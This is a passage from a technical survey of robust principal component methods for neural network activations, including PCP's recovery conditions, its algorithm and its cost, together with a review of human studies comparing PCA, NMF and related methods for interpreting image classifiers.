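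In the fur and grass table, we again change neuron 2's activation on the sky patch from 0 to 100. The recommended λ for four rows, 0.5, is too low for such a small matrix, and PCP doesn't return the ideal split. With any λ from 0.61 to 0.81, L is the original table and S contains only the 100. The principal components of L are then the same as before the corruption, fur plus grass and fur minus grass. PC1 no longer points at neuron 2, but it still combines fur and grass instead of isolating either one.

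### When PCP finds the right split

Suppose that X really is the sum of a low-rank matrix L₀ and a sparse matrix S₀. Candès and colleagues prove that PCP with the recommended λ returns exactly L₀ and S₀, with probability very close to 1, under three conditions:

- L₀ is incoherent, meaning that its singular vectors are spread over many tokens and many neurons.
- The positions of the non-zero entries of S₀ are uniformly random.
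- The rank of L₀ is at most ρᵣ · min(n, d) / (μ (log max(n, d))²), and S₀ has at most ρₛ · nd non-zero entries.

Here ρᵣ and ρₛ are positive constants that the theorem doesn't specify, and μ measures how concentrated L₀ is. If L₀ has rank r and singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then μ is the smallest number for which every row of U has squared length at most μr/n, every row of V has squared length at most μr/d, and no entry of UVᵀ exceeds √(μr/(nd)) in absolute value. If a singular vector is nonzero on only one token, μ is at least n/r and the permitted rank becomes very small.

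The entries of S₀ can have any size and sign, and a constant fraction of all entries can be corrupt.

The guarantee limits the rank more strictly. For a million tokens and 4,096 coordinates, (log n)² is about 191, so even if μ and ρᵣ were both 1, the guarantee would only cover ranks up to 21. PCP does much better than the guarantee in simulations. Candès and colleagues built random 3,000 × 3,000 matrices of rank 150, then corrupted 10% of the entries. PCP found the correct rank and the correct number of corrupted entries, with a relative error in L of 2.5 parts per million.

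Those simulations satisfy the conditions by design. In other cases the split can be ambiguous because L₀ is also sparse or S₀ also has low rank. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give an example in which the non-zero entries of S₀ fill one column and cancel that column of L₀. The corresponding neuron is then zero on every token in X, and we can't tell from X whether it was also zero in L₀.

They measure both dangers without assuming that L or S is random. Let ξ(L) be the size of the largest entry possible in a matrix that has no singular value above 1 and is the sum of two matrices, one with its columns in L's column space and the other with its rows in L's row space. Let η(S) be the largest singular value possible in a matrix whose non-zero entries lie within S's pattern and are at most 1 in size. A small ξ(L) means that L cannot resemble a sparse matrix, and a small η(S) means that S cannot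 resemble a low-rank one. Any non-zero matrix M satisfies ξ(M)η(M) ≥ 1, so no matrix can be both clearly low-rank and clearly sparse in this sense. PCP recovers the true split, for a suitable range of λ, if η(S₀)ξ(L₀) < 1/6.

This version holds even for the worst placement of errors, so its conditions are strict. In a corollary, the largest number of corrupted entries in any row or column, multiplied by a measure of how closely L₀ aligns with the axes, must be below 1/12. For 4,096 coordinates and rank 10, that measure is at least √(10/4,096), or 0.049, so the condition allows at most one corrupted entry per token and one per coordinate. Candès and colleagues can allow errors in a fixed percentage of the matrix because they assume the errors are placed randomly. The extreme values in language models are not, since they recur in a few coordinates.

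PCP can still work when its guarantee doesn't apply. Candès and colleagues ran it on 200 frames of airport surveillance video, with one column of the matrix per frame. Pedestrians occupy connected patches of pixels, so their positions are far from random. L still contained the background, and S contained the people walking through it. One person who stood still for the whole video ended up in L.

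### The algorithm, step by step

Lin, Chen and Ma (2010), in *The Augmented Lagrange Multiplier Method for Exact Recovery of Corrupted Low-Rank Matrices*, give the standard algorithm. Besides L and S it keeps a matrix Y of multipliers, which accumulates the mismatch between X and L + S, and a positive number β, which sets how heavily the mismatch counts. It starts with S = 0 and Y equal to a rescaled copy of X, then repeats these steps:

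1. Compute the SVD of X − S + Y/β. Subtract 1/β from every singular value, set any that become negative to zero, and multiply the factors back together to get the new L.
2. Compute X − L + Y/β. Move every entry towards zero by λ/β, and set entries smaller than that to zero. The result is the new S.
3. Add β(X − L − S) to Y.
4. Keep β or increase it, and stop once X − L − S is negligible.

The algorithm box for this method in the paper by Candès and colleagues has misprints. The thresholds should be 1/β and λ/β, not β and λβ, and the sign in front of Y in the first step is wrong.

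Lin and colleagues prove that the method converges to the optimum if β never decreases and the sum of 1/β over all iterations is infinite. They don't prove a convergence rate. If β grows geometrically, the sum is finite and the method may converge to a point that isn't optimal.

Nearly all of robust PCA's computing time goes into the SVDs. An earlier method needed about 10,000 iterations, each requiring as much computation as one SVD, and took eight hours on a matrix of dimension 800. With the multiplier method, Candès and colleagues needed only 15 to 17 partial SVDs on random matrices of any size they tried. But on 2009 desktop computers, the airport video took 806 iterations and 43 minutes, and a second video, of a lobby, took 561 iterations and 36 minutes. They suspect the videos took more iterations because real data deviate slightly from the low-rank plus sparse model. A faster variant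 that updates L and S once per multiplier step produced a visually similar split in under 50 iterations.

For a million tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, ordinary PCA builds the covariance matrix in one pass over the tokens, which takes about nd² = 1.7 × 10¹³ multiplications. Finding the eigenvectors of that 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes much less computation. PCP needs a new SVD at every iteration because S and Y have changed, and a full SVD takes at least as much computation as that PCA. PCP therefore takes as much computation as about 16 PCAs if activations behave like the random matrices, and as much as several hundred if they behave like the videos. Partial SVDs reduce the computation when L stays at low rank throughout.

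Current hardware can handle the arithmetic, but memory is more of a problem. PCA can discard each token after using it to update the covariance matrix, which takes 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision. PCP has to revisit every token, and X, L, S and Y take 16 gigabytes each if stored in full.

Sprechmann, Bronstein and Sapiro (2012), in *Learning Robust Low-Rank Representations*, avoid the SVDs by writing L as ZD, with k directions in D and one row of scores per input in Z. This replaces the nd entries of L with k(n + d) numbers. The new problem is not convex, but a stationary point is a global optimum if the remaining error is small enough. They also train small networks to imitate the solver, which run several orders of magnitude faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

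### Where a feature goes

The theorem assumes a true low-rank L₀ and a true sparse S₀. A feature in a neural network does not inherently belong to either, because its contribution to X has rank one and can also be sparse. λ determines whether PCP puts that contribution in the low-rank or the sparse part.

If the matrix contains only one feature, with the same size a on s of the n tokens and on q neurons, that feature forms a block of s × q equal entries. The only non-zero singular value of the block is a√(sq), so keeping the feature in L adds a√(sq) to the objective. Putting it in S adds λ times the sum of the entries, which is a·sq/√n because λ = 1/√n when n is at least d. S adds less than L when sq is below n, which means that the feature fires on less than 1/q of the tokens.

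With 1,000 tokens and a feature that involves 20 neurons, the cutoff is 50 tokens:

| Tokens on which the feature fires | Cost in L | Cost in S | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.1a | 6.3a | S |
| 50 | 31.6a | 31.6a | tie |
| 500 | 100a | 316a | L |

Comparing two objective values doesn't rule out a mixture of L and S with a lower value, but the optimality conditions in Chandrasekaran and colleagues and in Candès and colleagues do. A split is optimal if the same matrix Q meets two conditions. For the sparse part, Q must equal λ times the sign of S wherever S is non-zero, and its entries must be at most λ in absolute value elsewhere. For the low-rank part, Q must equal UVᵀ plus a matrix whose row and column spaces are perpendicular to L's and whose singular values are at most 1.

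If the whole feature is in L, then S = 0 and we can try Q = UVᵀ. Its non-zero entries are all 1/√(sq), which is at most λ = 1/√n exactly when sq ≥ n. If the whole feature is in S, then L = 0 and we can try a Q that equals λ on the block and zero elsewhere. Its largest singular value is λ√(sq), which is at most 1 exactly when sq ≤ n. So at least one of the two placements is always optimal, and both are optimal only when sq = n.

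The cutoff does not depend on the size a, so PCP would put a feature in the same part if it were a thousand times stronger. The cutoff is also a frequency, so fitting PCP to a random sample of at least d tokens does not change it.

The number of neurons a feature spreads over strongly affects whether it goes to S or L. A feature spread evenly over 2,000 neurons goes to S only if it fires on fewer than 1 in 2,000 tokens, while a feature confined to one neuron goes to S unless it fires on every token. The AlphaZero-sized example from the first section, active in 100 of 640,000 rows and all 256 columns, goes to S if its entries are equal in size. It would have to be active in more than 2,500 rows to go to L.

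For this kind of feature, the concentration μ in the recovery theorem is nd/(sq), so the theorem guarantees that the feature stays in L only if sq exceeds n(log n)²/ρᵣ. The actual cutoff is also a threshold on sq, but a lower one.

Candès and colleagues present PCP's lack of a tuning parameter as an advantage, and it is one for recovering a known L₀. But λ acts as a frequency filter when PCP is used to sort features. For any λ, the cutoff is sq = 1/λ², so doubling λ divides the cutoff by four, and the 20-neuron feature above would then need only 13 tokens to reach L. Candès and colleagues recommend starting with λ = 1/√max(n, d) as a rule of thumb and adjusting it based on knowledge of the data. They got slightly better results on the lobby video with twice that value. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest solving the problem for many values of λ and looking for a range over which the split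 stays the same. If the features' frequencies vary widely, there may be no such range, because each change in λ moves a few more features across the cutoff.

The rule is exact for a single feature, and for several features that share no tokens and no neurons. But a rare feature can stay in L even below the cutoff if its direction is close to those already in L, because it then adds little to the nuclear norm. Many directions overlap like this in superposition, so the 1/q rule is only a guide there. If a feature is active on every token but has an extremely large value on one of them, the best split can also divide the feature, with most of that value in S and the rest in L.

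### What L and S can tell a reader

The components come from an SVD of L, so they have the same rotational ambiguity as in PCA. PCP does not remove it, because the nuclear norm depends only on singular values. Sprechmann and colleagues use the identity that ‖L‖* is the minimum, over all factorizations L = ZD, of half the sum of squared scores plus half the sum of squared loadings. Rotating the scores and loadings together changes neither sum. PCP's absolute-value penalty is the kind that favours particular axes in a sparse autoencoder, but it applies to the entries of S rather than to the scores.

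That makes S sparse in neurons, but not necessarily in features. If we rotate the layer's coordinates so that a one-neuron feature spreads evenly over 256 coordinates, its cutoff falls from every token to 1 token in 256, even though the feature and its frequency have not changed. In a residual stream, whose axes have no special role, the split therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

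PCP can also leave nothing in L. Suppose a ReLU layer has a separate neuron for each feature, and each neuron fires independently on a random 10% of tokens. If there are many more tokens than neurons, the optimality conditions imply that PCP puts the entire matrix in S. Robust PCA then returns no components, even though the layer is easy to interpret.

Robust PCA does not divide S into components. It puts rare features, single-neuron features and errors in the same matrix without distinguishing them, so a researcher who discards S as corruption may lose the most specific features in the layer. S can also be the part one wants to study. For a table of documents and words, Candès and colleagues suggest that L could capture the common vocabulary and S the few key words that distinguish each document. Separating S into features that can be named would still take a second method, such as NMF or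 a sparse autoencoder.

Neither L nor S has to be non-negative, even if X is. If every neuron in a layer has the value 1 on a random 99% of tokens and 0 on the rest, the natural split has an L full of ones and an S with −1 wherever a neuron was off, so ordinary ReLU zeros appear as negative errors. Candès and colleagues mention that L could be constrained to be non-negative, but standard PCP doesn't include this constraint.

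Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Principal Component Completion* that the sum L + S does not fit most applications, because an outlier replaces the background instead of being added to it. For example, a pedestrian in front of a wall hides the wall. PCP then returns the difference between pedestrian and wall in S, and the user has to apply a threshold to decide which entries belong to the pedestrian. Their method searches for the positions of the outliers directly. The exact version of this search is NP-hard, so they approximate it with a Bayesian model that assigns each block of entries to the background or the foreground without a separate threshold. They report good results on colour video and hyperspectral images.

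The objection affects S more than L. Replacing an entry of L₀ with a new value is the same as adding the difference between them, and the recovery theorem allows any values in S₀, so the components of L are as reliable as before. But S contains the difference rather than the new value, so its entries need careful interpretation when the new value is close to the background. If 100 replaces a background of 2, S contains 98, but if 3 replaces 2, S contains only 1.

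Whether a sparse change adds to the underlying value or replaces it depends on the layer. In the residual stream, a large value written by one MLP is added to what was there. A ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero, which is closer to a pedestrian blocking the background in a video.

PCA scores a new token on each component with a single dot product, whereas PCP splits only the matrix it was given. To score a new token against an existing L, Sprechmann and colleagues solve a small optimisation problem that finds the scores and a sparse vector of outliers together. With the dot product alone, an extreme coordinate in the new token would affect the scores.

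### Small noise and whole bad rows

Real activations are never exactly a low-rank matrix plus a sparse one. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2010) adds a third part, small noise in every entry. Stable PCP minimises the same objective but only requires L + S to be close to X. Zhou and colleagues prove that the error in L is at most proportional to the noise level, even if a constant fraction of entries is grossly corrupted.

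The size of a feature matters again in this version. Sprechmann and colleagues write its objective as a squared error plus one weight times ‖L‖* and a second weight times ‖S‖₁. The method treats a lone feature as noise, leaving it out of both L and S, if its singular value a√(sq) is below the first weight and its entries are below the second.

When whole rows are corrupted, robust PCA needs a different penalty. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, write X = L + C, where C is non-zero in only a few rows (columns in their layout). They minimise ‖L‖* plus λ times the sum of the Euclidean lengths of C's rows, so the penalty removes or keeps each token as a whole. McCoy and Tropp (2010), in *Two Proposals for Robust PCA Using Semidefinite Programming*, independently proposed the same optimisation problem under the name low-leverage decomposition, as the review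 *Robust Subspace Learning* (2017) notes.

PCP has no guarantee when every entry of a data point is corrupt, but outlier pursuit does. Xu and colleagues state that PCP fails in this case, which is too sweeping for very tall matrices. By the 1/q rule, PCP puts one evenly filled bad row in an otherwise empty matrix into S whenever n exceeds d. Outlier pursuit recovers the space that the good rows span, and identifies the bad rows that lie outside it, if the fraction γ of bad rows satisfies γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μr). For rank 10 and the ideal μ of 1, that allows about 0.7% of tokens to be bad. No method can succeed without further assumptions once γ reaches 1/(r + 1), or about 9% for rank 10.

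Outlier pursuit has an advantage for residual streams because rotating the coordinates doesn't change the row lengths, and so doesn't change the split. The guarantee also requires only that enough tokens support each direction of L, which no longer has to be spread over many neurons.

That last requirement is hard for rare features to meet. If a lone feature fires with equal strength on s tokens, the same calculation as for PCP gives a cutoff of s = 1/λ², regardless of how many neurons it involves. With the λ in the theorem of Xu and colleagues, this is about 5.4γn. With λ set for 0.1% bad tokens, the method would therefore class a lone feature as an outlier if it fired on fewer than 0.54% of tokens. PCP's cutoff for a feature spread over 2,000 coordinates is 0.05% of tokens.

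### Robust variances and covariances

Statisticians were making PCA robust long before PCP. Their methods leave X whole and change how they measure its centre and spread.

Spherical PCA is the simplest. It finds a robust centre, moves each token's row to distance 1 from that centre along the line that joins them, and runs PCA on the result. *A Fast Iterative Robust Principal Component Analysis Method* (Ouermi, Li and Johnson, 2025) traces it to work by Locantore and colleagues in 1999. Every token gets the same weight, whatever its norm, so a token that barely differs from the centre, perhaps only through noise, counts as much as one with a strongly active feature.

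Other methods estimate a covariance matrix from a subset of the data chosen to exclude outliers. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) uses the h rows, at least half of the total, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. These are roughly the most compact cloud of h tokens. ROBPCA combines the MCD with projections of the data onto many directions, which makes it usable in high dimensions. *RobPy* (Leyder, Raymaekers and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python package that includes both ROBPCA and spherical PCA.

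Looking for a compact majority of tokens fails when activations are sparse. If a neuron is zero on at least h tokens, the MCD can choose its h tokens from among them. The neuron then has no variance in that subset, so the determinant is zero and no other subset can have a smaller one. The estimate discards every token on which the neuron was active. Even scaling the neurons robustly fails, because a common robust measure of spread, the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median), is zero for any neuron that is inactive on more than half the tokens.

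A milder remedy replaces the square in PCA's definition of variance with an absolute value, so PC1 becomes the direction with the largest average absolute score. McCoy and Tropp prove that finding this direction exactly is NP-hard, and give a randomised algorithm that reaches at least about 80% of the best value with high probability, and typically at least 95% in practice. A single extreme row can still distort the result, though less than it distorts PCA.

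This measure favours mixtures of sparse features over the features themselves. Take the two independent features from the previous section, perpendicular and each active a tenth of the time. Every direction in their plane has the same variance, so PCA does not single out any of them. The average absolute centred score, however, is 0.18 along either feature and 0.23 along their sum. Robust measures of spread give less weight to rare large values, which are what a sparse feature produces. ICA and varimax are designed to find the directions that these methods give less weight to.

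Methods that accept or reject whole rows have a further problem if the errors affect single entries. According to Leyder and colleagues, if a random fraction ε of entries is bad, the expected fraction of rows with at least one bad entry is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ, where d is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates and 0.1% bad entries, 98% of tokens contain at least one, so there is no clean majority to find. Their package therefore also includes a version of the MCD that flags individual entries, and a fast alternative called wrapping, which shrinks extreme entries before computing an ordinary covariance.

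These methods are also slower than PCA. According to Ouermi and colleagues, each refinement step of the MCD requires on the order of d³ + nd² operations, about as many as one PCA, and the algorithm takes many steps. They propose building up the trusted subset in batches. In a test with 1,000 points in ten dimensions, 40% of them outliers clustered around a single point, their method excluded the outliers, while a fast version of the MCD and another recent method included them.

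### When plain PCA is enough

Ordinary PCA is sometimes enough when the corruption is sparse. Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2025), in *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference*, calculate how strong a signal must be for ordinary PCA to find it. They study a symmetric N × N matrix made of a rank-one signal of strength θ plus sparse noise. Each row of the noise has a limited number of non-zero entries, c on average, however large N grows.

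With the dense noise of classical theory, the top eigenvector starts to align with the signal at the signal strength where an eigenvalue separates from the bulk. Sparse noise whose entries don't average to zero can make these two events happen at different signal strengths, because such noise has a large eigenvalue of its own. As the signal strength θ grows, the signal's eigenvalue first leaves the bulk but remains below the noise eigenvalue. In this range, PC1 aligns with the noise and carries no information about the signal. Once θ passes a higher threshold, the signal's eigenvalue becomes the largest, and the overlap between PC1 and the signal jumps from zero to a substantial value.

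In the simplest case, every row of the noise has exactly four entries equal to 1. The signal's eigenvalue separates from the bulk at θ = 1.15 and becomes the largest at θ = 2.67. Between these thresholds, the second eigenvector aligns with the signal. A researcher who finds that PC1 only reflects a few odd entries might therefore look at PC2 before running PCP.

The result covers one signal in a symmetric matrix, and activation matrices are neither symmetric nor of rank one. More importantly, it requires the noise entries to have a fixed maximum size. Larger noise entries raise the noise eigenvalue, so the signal must be stronger to exceed it, whereas PCP's guarantee holds for errors of any size. Plain PCA can tolerate many small, scattered errors but has no protection against a few activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest.

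## Human labelling studies on image networks

Image classifiers make it easy to test these arguments with people, because a researcher can show them a handful of pictures that represent a component and ask what the pictures have in common. Many of these networks also end in a ReLU feature map, a grid with one activation vector for each region of the image. ReLU makes these activations non-negative, and in theory NMF suits non-negative activations better than PCA does.

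### A matching test for PCA, k-means and NMF

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) compared the three methods with human participants in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. They used ResNet50 and Inception-V3 classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and a second ResNet50 fine-tuned on bird species. For each class, they stacked the activation vectors from every image region into a matrix and ran each method on it with ten components.

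Participants saw an image with one region highlighted, next to five components from the same class. Five example images illustrated each component. The task was to choose the component that the region belonged to, so guessing would give 20%. After five practice images there were 15 test images. The 157 people who completed the study, all from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, each worked with one method and one network. Their average accuracy was:

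| Network and data | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA on all three networks (p < 0.001 for each). NMF beat k-means significantly only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). k-means beat PCA on both versions of ResNet50 but not on Inception-V3 (p = 0.75), an exception not mentioned in the paper's text.

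PCA's score of 37.8% is closer to guessing than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20%. About 40% of people who guess on 15 questions would get fewer than three right and be excluded, and the remaining guessers would average 27%.

The nine groups had about 17 people each. Given how much scores varied within groups, a study of this size can reliably detect differences of about 12 percentage points or more. The gaps between NMF and PCA (23 to 37 points) are well above that, but the study is too small to determine whether NMF is slightly better than k-means. Participants also judged only 15 components per method and network, a limit that recruiting more people would not fix. The significance tests show that other people would probably find the same components easier or harder, but they don't measure how much the result depends on which 15 components or which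 three networks the researchers used.

Automated measures can cover many more components than human labelling can. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) scores a direction by the average similarity between the images that activate it most. This index can be computed for individual neurons or for directions found by PCA, sparse coding or k-means.

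#### Confidence without recognition

Participants also rated their confidence, which barely differed between the methods on ImageNet. With ResNet50, the PCA group was right 37.8% of the time and reported 78.3% confidence, while the NMF group was right 74.4% of the time and reported 77.7%. The PCA group was significantly less confident than the NMF group only on the birds (61.1% against 79.5%).

The participants' written labels gave similar results. Each participant described every candidate component in one or two words, and Zhang and colleagues used word vectors to measure how similar the descriptions were across people. On the two ImageNet networks, average similarity was slightly higher for NMF than for PCA (0.59 against 0.52, and 0.57 against 0.49), but the differences were not significant. On the birds, NMF and k-means both averaged 0.70, significantly higher than PCA's 0.59. Ratings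 of how understandable, sufficient and complete the explanations were did not differ significantly between methods on any network. Satisfaction differed only on the birds, where people preferred k-means to PCA.

People can feel sure about a principal component and describe it in similar words, yet fail to recognise it in a new image. Anyone who labels components from their top-scoring images should therefore test the labels on other images.

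Part of PCA's deficit may come from how the study displayed the components. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and highlighted regions above 0.5. An NMF score of zero means the concept is absent, so those regions normally stay unhighlighted. But if a principal component has equally strong features at its positive and negative ends, a region with neither feature scores exactly 0.5, and tiny variations determine whether it is highlighted. The example images also came only from the positive end, so participants weren't shown what the negative end represents. Showing both ends might have helped, though people would also have had to learn two concepts per component.

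#### PCA was the most faithful to the network

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the network's behaviour each set of components preserved. They rebuilt the feature maps from the components, passed them through the rest of the network, and compared the predictions with the original ones, using ResNet50 on both data sets with 5 to 50 components per class. PCA changed the predicted class least often and the class score by the least. NMF was close behind, but the gap widened as the number of components grew, and k-means was worst.

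The order follows from how tightly each method constrains its scores. The components that preserved the most information were the least recognisable to people, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to choosing a method for labelling.

Still, faithfulness matters if the components are meant to explain a prediction. After the last feature map, these networks only average over image regions and apply one linear layer, so the score for a class is exactly the sum of one term per component (its average score times a fixed weight), a term for what the reconstruction missed, and a constant. If the missed part is large, readable components explain only a fraction of the decision. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, where an exact explanation is essential, the original final layers could be discarded and the reconstruction used for classification instead. With 30 or more components, this lowers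 accuracy by 2 to 5% for NMF and PCA.

### How the use of NMF developed

Zhang and colleagues credit *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) with applying NMF to feature maps before they did. In that paper, Chris Olah and colleagues offered NMF as one of several ways to group activations in a visual interface.

In the same year, Collins and colleagues used NMF to find matching parts across a set of images, and checked the results against outlines that people had drawn. All the images share one set of directions, so a component that highlights the head of one elephant should highlight the head of every other. Each component produces a heat map for each image, which they scored by dividing the area it shares with the outline by the total area the two cover. With a single component and an extra step to sharpen its edges, the method scored 76% on a set of elephant photographs, against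 75% for the best of three methods built for finding a common object. On photographs of a gymnast, it scored 52%, against 94% for a purpose-built method. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a single component will cover the object and not the background. The outlines test where a component is active, which is easier to score than whether people can name it.

Zhang and colleagues then connected the components to the network's predictions and ran the comparison with PCA. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses a different matrix. It collects images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, cuts them into crops, averages the activations over each crop and runs NMF on the result. It also estimates each component's importance by randomly scaling the scores and measuring how much of the variation in the output is due to that component.

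CRAFT also adds a recursive step, because distinct concepts can merge near the output, where a classifier makes the activations of images in the same class more similar. When a component is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest on it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the component into sub-concepts.

Fel, Picard and colleagues tested this with 36 machine learning experts and 37 laypeople. Participants looked for the intruder among five crops, one of which came from a different concept of the same class. Experts found it 70% of the time for the original concepts and 75% for the sub-concepts, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.18). Laypeople found it 61% and 67% of the time (p = 0.043). Chance was 20%, so the NMF concepts were fairly coherent even before recursion, which improved them slightly at best. In a second task,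 participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts and chose which of the two it fitted better. Experts and laypeople both chose the sub-concept about three-quarters of the time.

The CRAFT paper also tested whether its explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions. Participants studied the classifier's decisions along with explanations, then predicted its decisions on new images. The score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had no explanations. CRAFT scored 1.53 on telling huskies from wolves, where the classifier has a bias for users to discover, and average accuracy rose from 62% to 94%. On the same task, the best heat-map method without concepts scored 1.34, and ACE, an earlier concept method based on clustering, scored 1.15. CRAFT scored 1.15 on classifying leaves, but only 0.87 on telling two species of fox apart, which means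 people predicted the classifier better without explanations. These results support the claim that NMF components can be useful to people, but none of the tests included PCA, so they don't show how the two methods compare.

#### A concept that is always present

Fel and colleagues, in their 2023 comparison of NMF, PCA and k-means, suggest that PCA may miss an obvious concept if it varies little within a class. For example, if every image of a dog contains a dog's head, the head adds little variation within the dog class. This reason to distrust PCA is separate from the problems with signs and perpendicular directions.

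A feature that equals 1 on a fraction p of the rows and 0 on the others has variance p(1 − p), so a feature present in 99% of the rows has the same variance, 0.0099, as one present in 1%. A feature present in every row has zero variance, and centring removes it. It then appears only in the mean, which people rarely inspect when they label components.

PCA subtracts the mean, so it can miss a feature that is present in every row, such as the dog's head when each row is a whole photograph of a dog. An SVD without centring avoids this problem because it keeps the mean. In the matching test, each row was one region of an image, and most regions of a dog photograph don't show the head. The head therefore varies from row to row, so centring can't explain much of PCA's poor result in that test. Fel and colleagues also note that PCA's perpendicular directions may suit an analysis of all classes at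 once better than an analysis of a single class.

They also checked whether reconstructed activations look like real ones by measuring each reconstruction's distance from nearby real activations. PCA's reconstructions were further away than NMF's in all three networks, though in one the difference was tiny (0.16 against 0.15). Negative values in PCA's reconstructions are a likely cause.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a concept affects the prediction, however. Grass may account for much of the activation on photographs of St Bernards without helping the network to recognise the breed. *FACE* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to NMF for any difference between the network's predictions from the original activations and those from the reconstructed ones. This pushes NMF towards concepts that the classifier uses, but doesn't necessarily make them easier for people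 to name.

### Evidence in favour of principal components

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) judged PCA much more favourably in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*. They compared principal components with individual neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier.

For each principal component or neuron, Dey and colleagues chose evenly spaced points between its lowest and highest values and found image patches whose activations were closest to each point. The patches form a strip that should change gradually along its length. Twenty-two participants saw each strip in two versions, one in order and one shuffled, and had to pick the ordered one. The researchers report that, on average, participants did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer. The advantage was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first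 two fully connected layers.

Principal components also explained the variance with far fewer dimensions than individual neurons did. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components explained 80% of the variance, while explaining the same share took the 2,782 highest-variance neurons. In most layers, removing the leading components also reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons did. The first result is expected because PCA maximizes the variance explained, but the second is informative because PCA doesn't take the network's output into account.

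*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many distinct visual concepts matched individual units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, then rotated the layer's axes at random. The number of matching concepts fell significantly. Neurons are therefore more interpretable than arbitrary directions, which makes them a meaningful baseline for other methods.

Dey and colleagues found principal components easier to read than neurons, and Zhang and colleagues found them harder to read than NMF components. Both results would fit a ranking with NMF first, PCA second and neurons last. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) provide partial evidence on how NMF compares with neurons. In three online experiments with 481 participants, they compared neurons with directions from dictionary methods, a group in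 which they include NMF and sparse autoencoders. Participants had to recognise the pattern common to a direction's top images and find it again in new ones. In both ResNet50 and VGG16, participants did better with the dictionary directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

But the ranking is a guess, because the studies used different networks and tasks. The ordering test is also easier to pass than the matching test. For example, the strip for the toy table's fur-minus-grass component would run from grass, through patches with neither or both, to fur. Most people could tell that strip from a shuffled one, even though the component mixes two features. Passing the test therefore shows that a direction corresponds to some orderly visual change, but not that it corresponds to one concept.

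Dey and colleagues also used conditions that suited PCA better. They recorded activations before the ReLU, so negative values were real activations rather than artefacts of the method. They sampled all of ImageNet, whereas Zhang and colleagues factorised one class at a time. Their strips showed both ends of each component, and they looked at the leading components, which are the most likely to match single features.

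#### Singular vectors that people could name

Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, also report good results for the SVD on Inception-V3. They averaged the activations over each image and computed the singular vectors of the resulting matrix. For each class, they ranked a vector highly if images of that class scored more strongly on it than images of other classes did, and if a change along it would alter that class's score more than the scores of other classes.

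Thirty participants completed three tasks. In the first, they saw four image segments from the top vector of one class and one from another vector, and found the intruder 88% of the time. In the second, they labelled the concept three segments shared, and Graziani and colleagues judged all the labels correct. In the third, they said whether they agreed with other people's labels, and agreement was above 91% on every question.

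These figures are high, but they describe selected vectors. The intruder task used ten, each chosen from about 2,000 as the most relevant to a different class. The 88% does not show that SVD directions are more coherent than NMF ones, because the intruder came from an unrelated vector, whereas in the CRAFT study it came from the same class and probably looked more similar. The study tested no second method for comparison. It shows that some SVD directions are easy to name after a relevance filter, but gives no estimate for the rest.

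In a longer paper from the same group, *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023) found that the top vector for police vans responded to tyres and police lettering, but also to dogs. Another vector responded to babies, teddy bears and necklaces. To detect such mixtures, they clustered the images with the highest scores on each vector and counted the clusters. Most singular vectors had one cluster, while neurons were much more likely to have at least two.

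That count probably makes the singular vectors look more interpretable than they are. The clustering covers only the highest scores, so it can't detect a second concept at the negative end. Neurons after a ReLU don't have this problem because their activations are never negative.

When a vector did have several clusters, Graziani and colleagues replaced it with one direction per cluster, which separated the vans from the dogs. This repair takes little extra work once you have an SVD, and it works by dropping the method's defining requirement that the directions be perpendicular.

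### The practical limits of NMF

The human evidence favours NMF on non-negative activations, but some features don't suit it even there. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, built an artificial layer of 28 filters that detect edges. The filters differed in three known properties: the spacing of the edges, their angle, and whether dark comes before light or light before dark. The researchers then looked for each property in visualisations of the components:

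| Property | PCA | ICA | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | found | found | not found |
| Angle | not found | found | not found |
| Order of dark and light | found | found | not found |

The results were the same with three components and with six. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed the angle because its components must be perpendicular, and that NMF failed because its scores can't be negative. This is plausible, since dark-then-light and light-then-dark are opposites, and a single signed score describes a change between them well. NMF is better suited to parts that are absent or present to some degree, like a beak or a wheel.

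In the first layer of InceptionV1, a real network, PCA with 16 components found five of the seven properties the researchers expected, and ICA found all seven. The researchers interpreted the components themselves, knowing what they were looking for, and they warn about confirmation bias. Unlike the artificial layer, InceptionV1 had no known answer to check their interpretations against.

NMF also can't run on the pre-ReLU AlexNet activations, because some are negative. Semi-NMF, which Shafran and colleagues use on language models, is an alternative.

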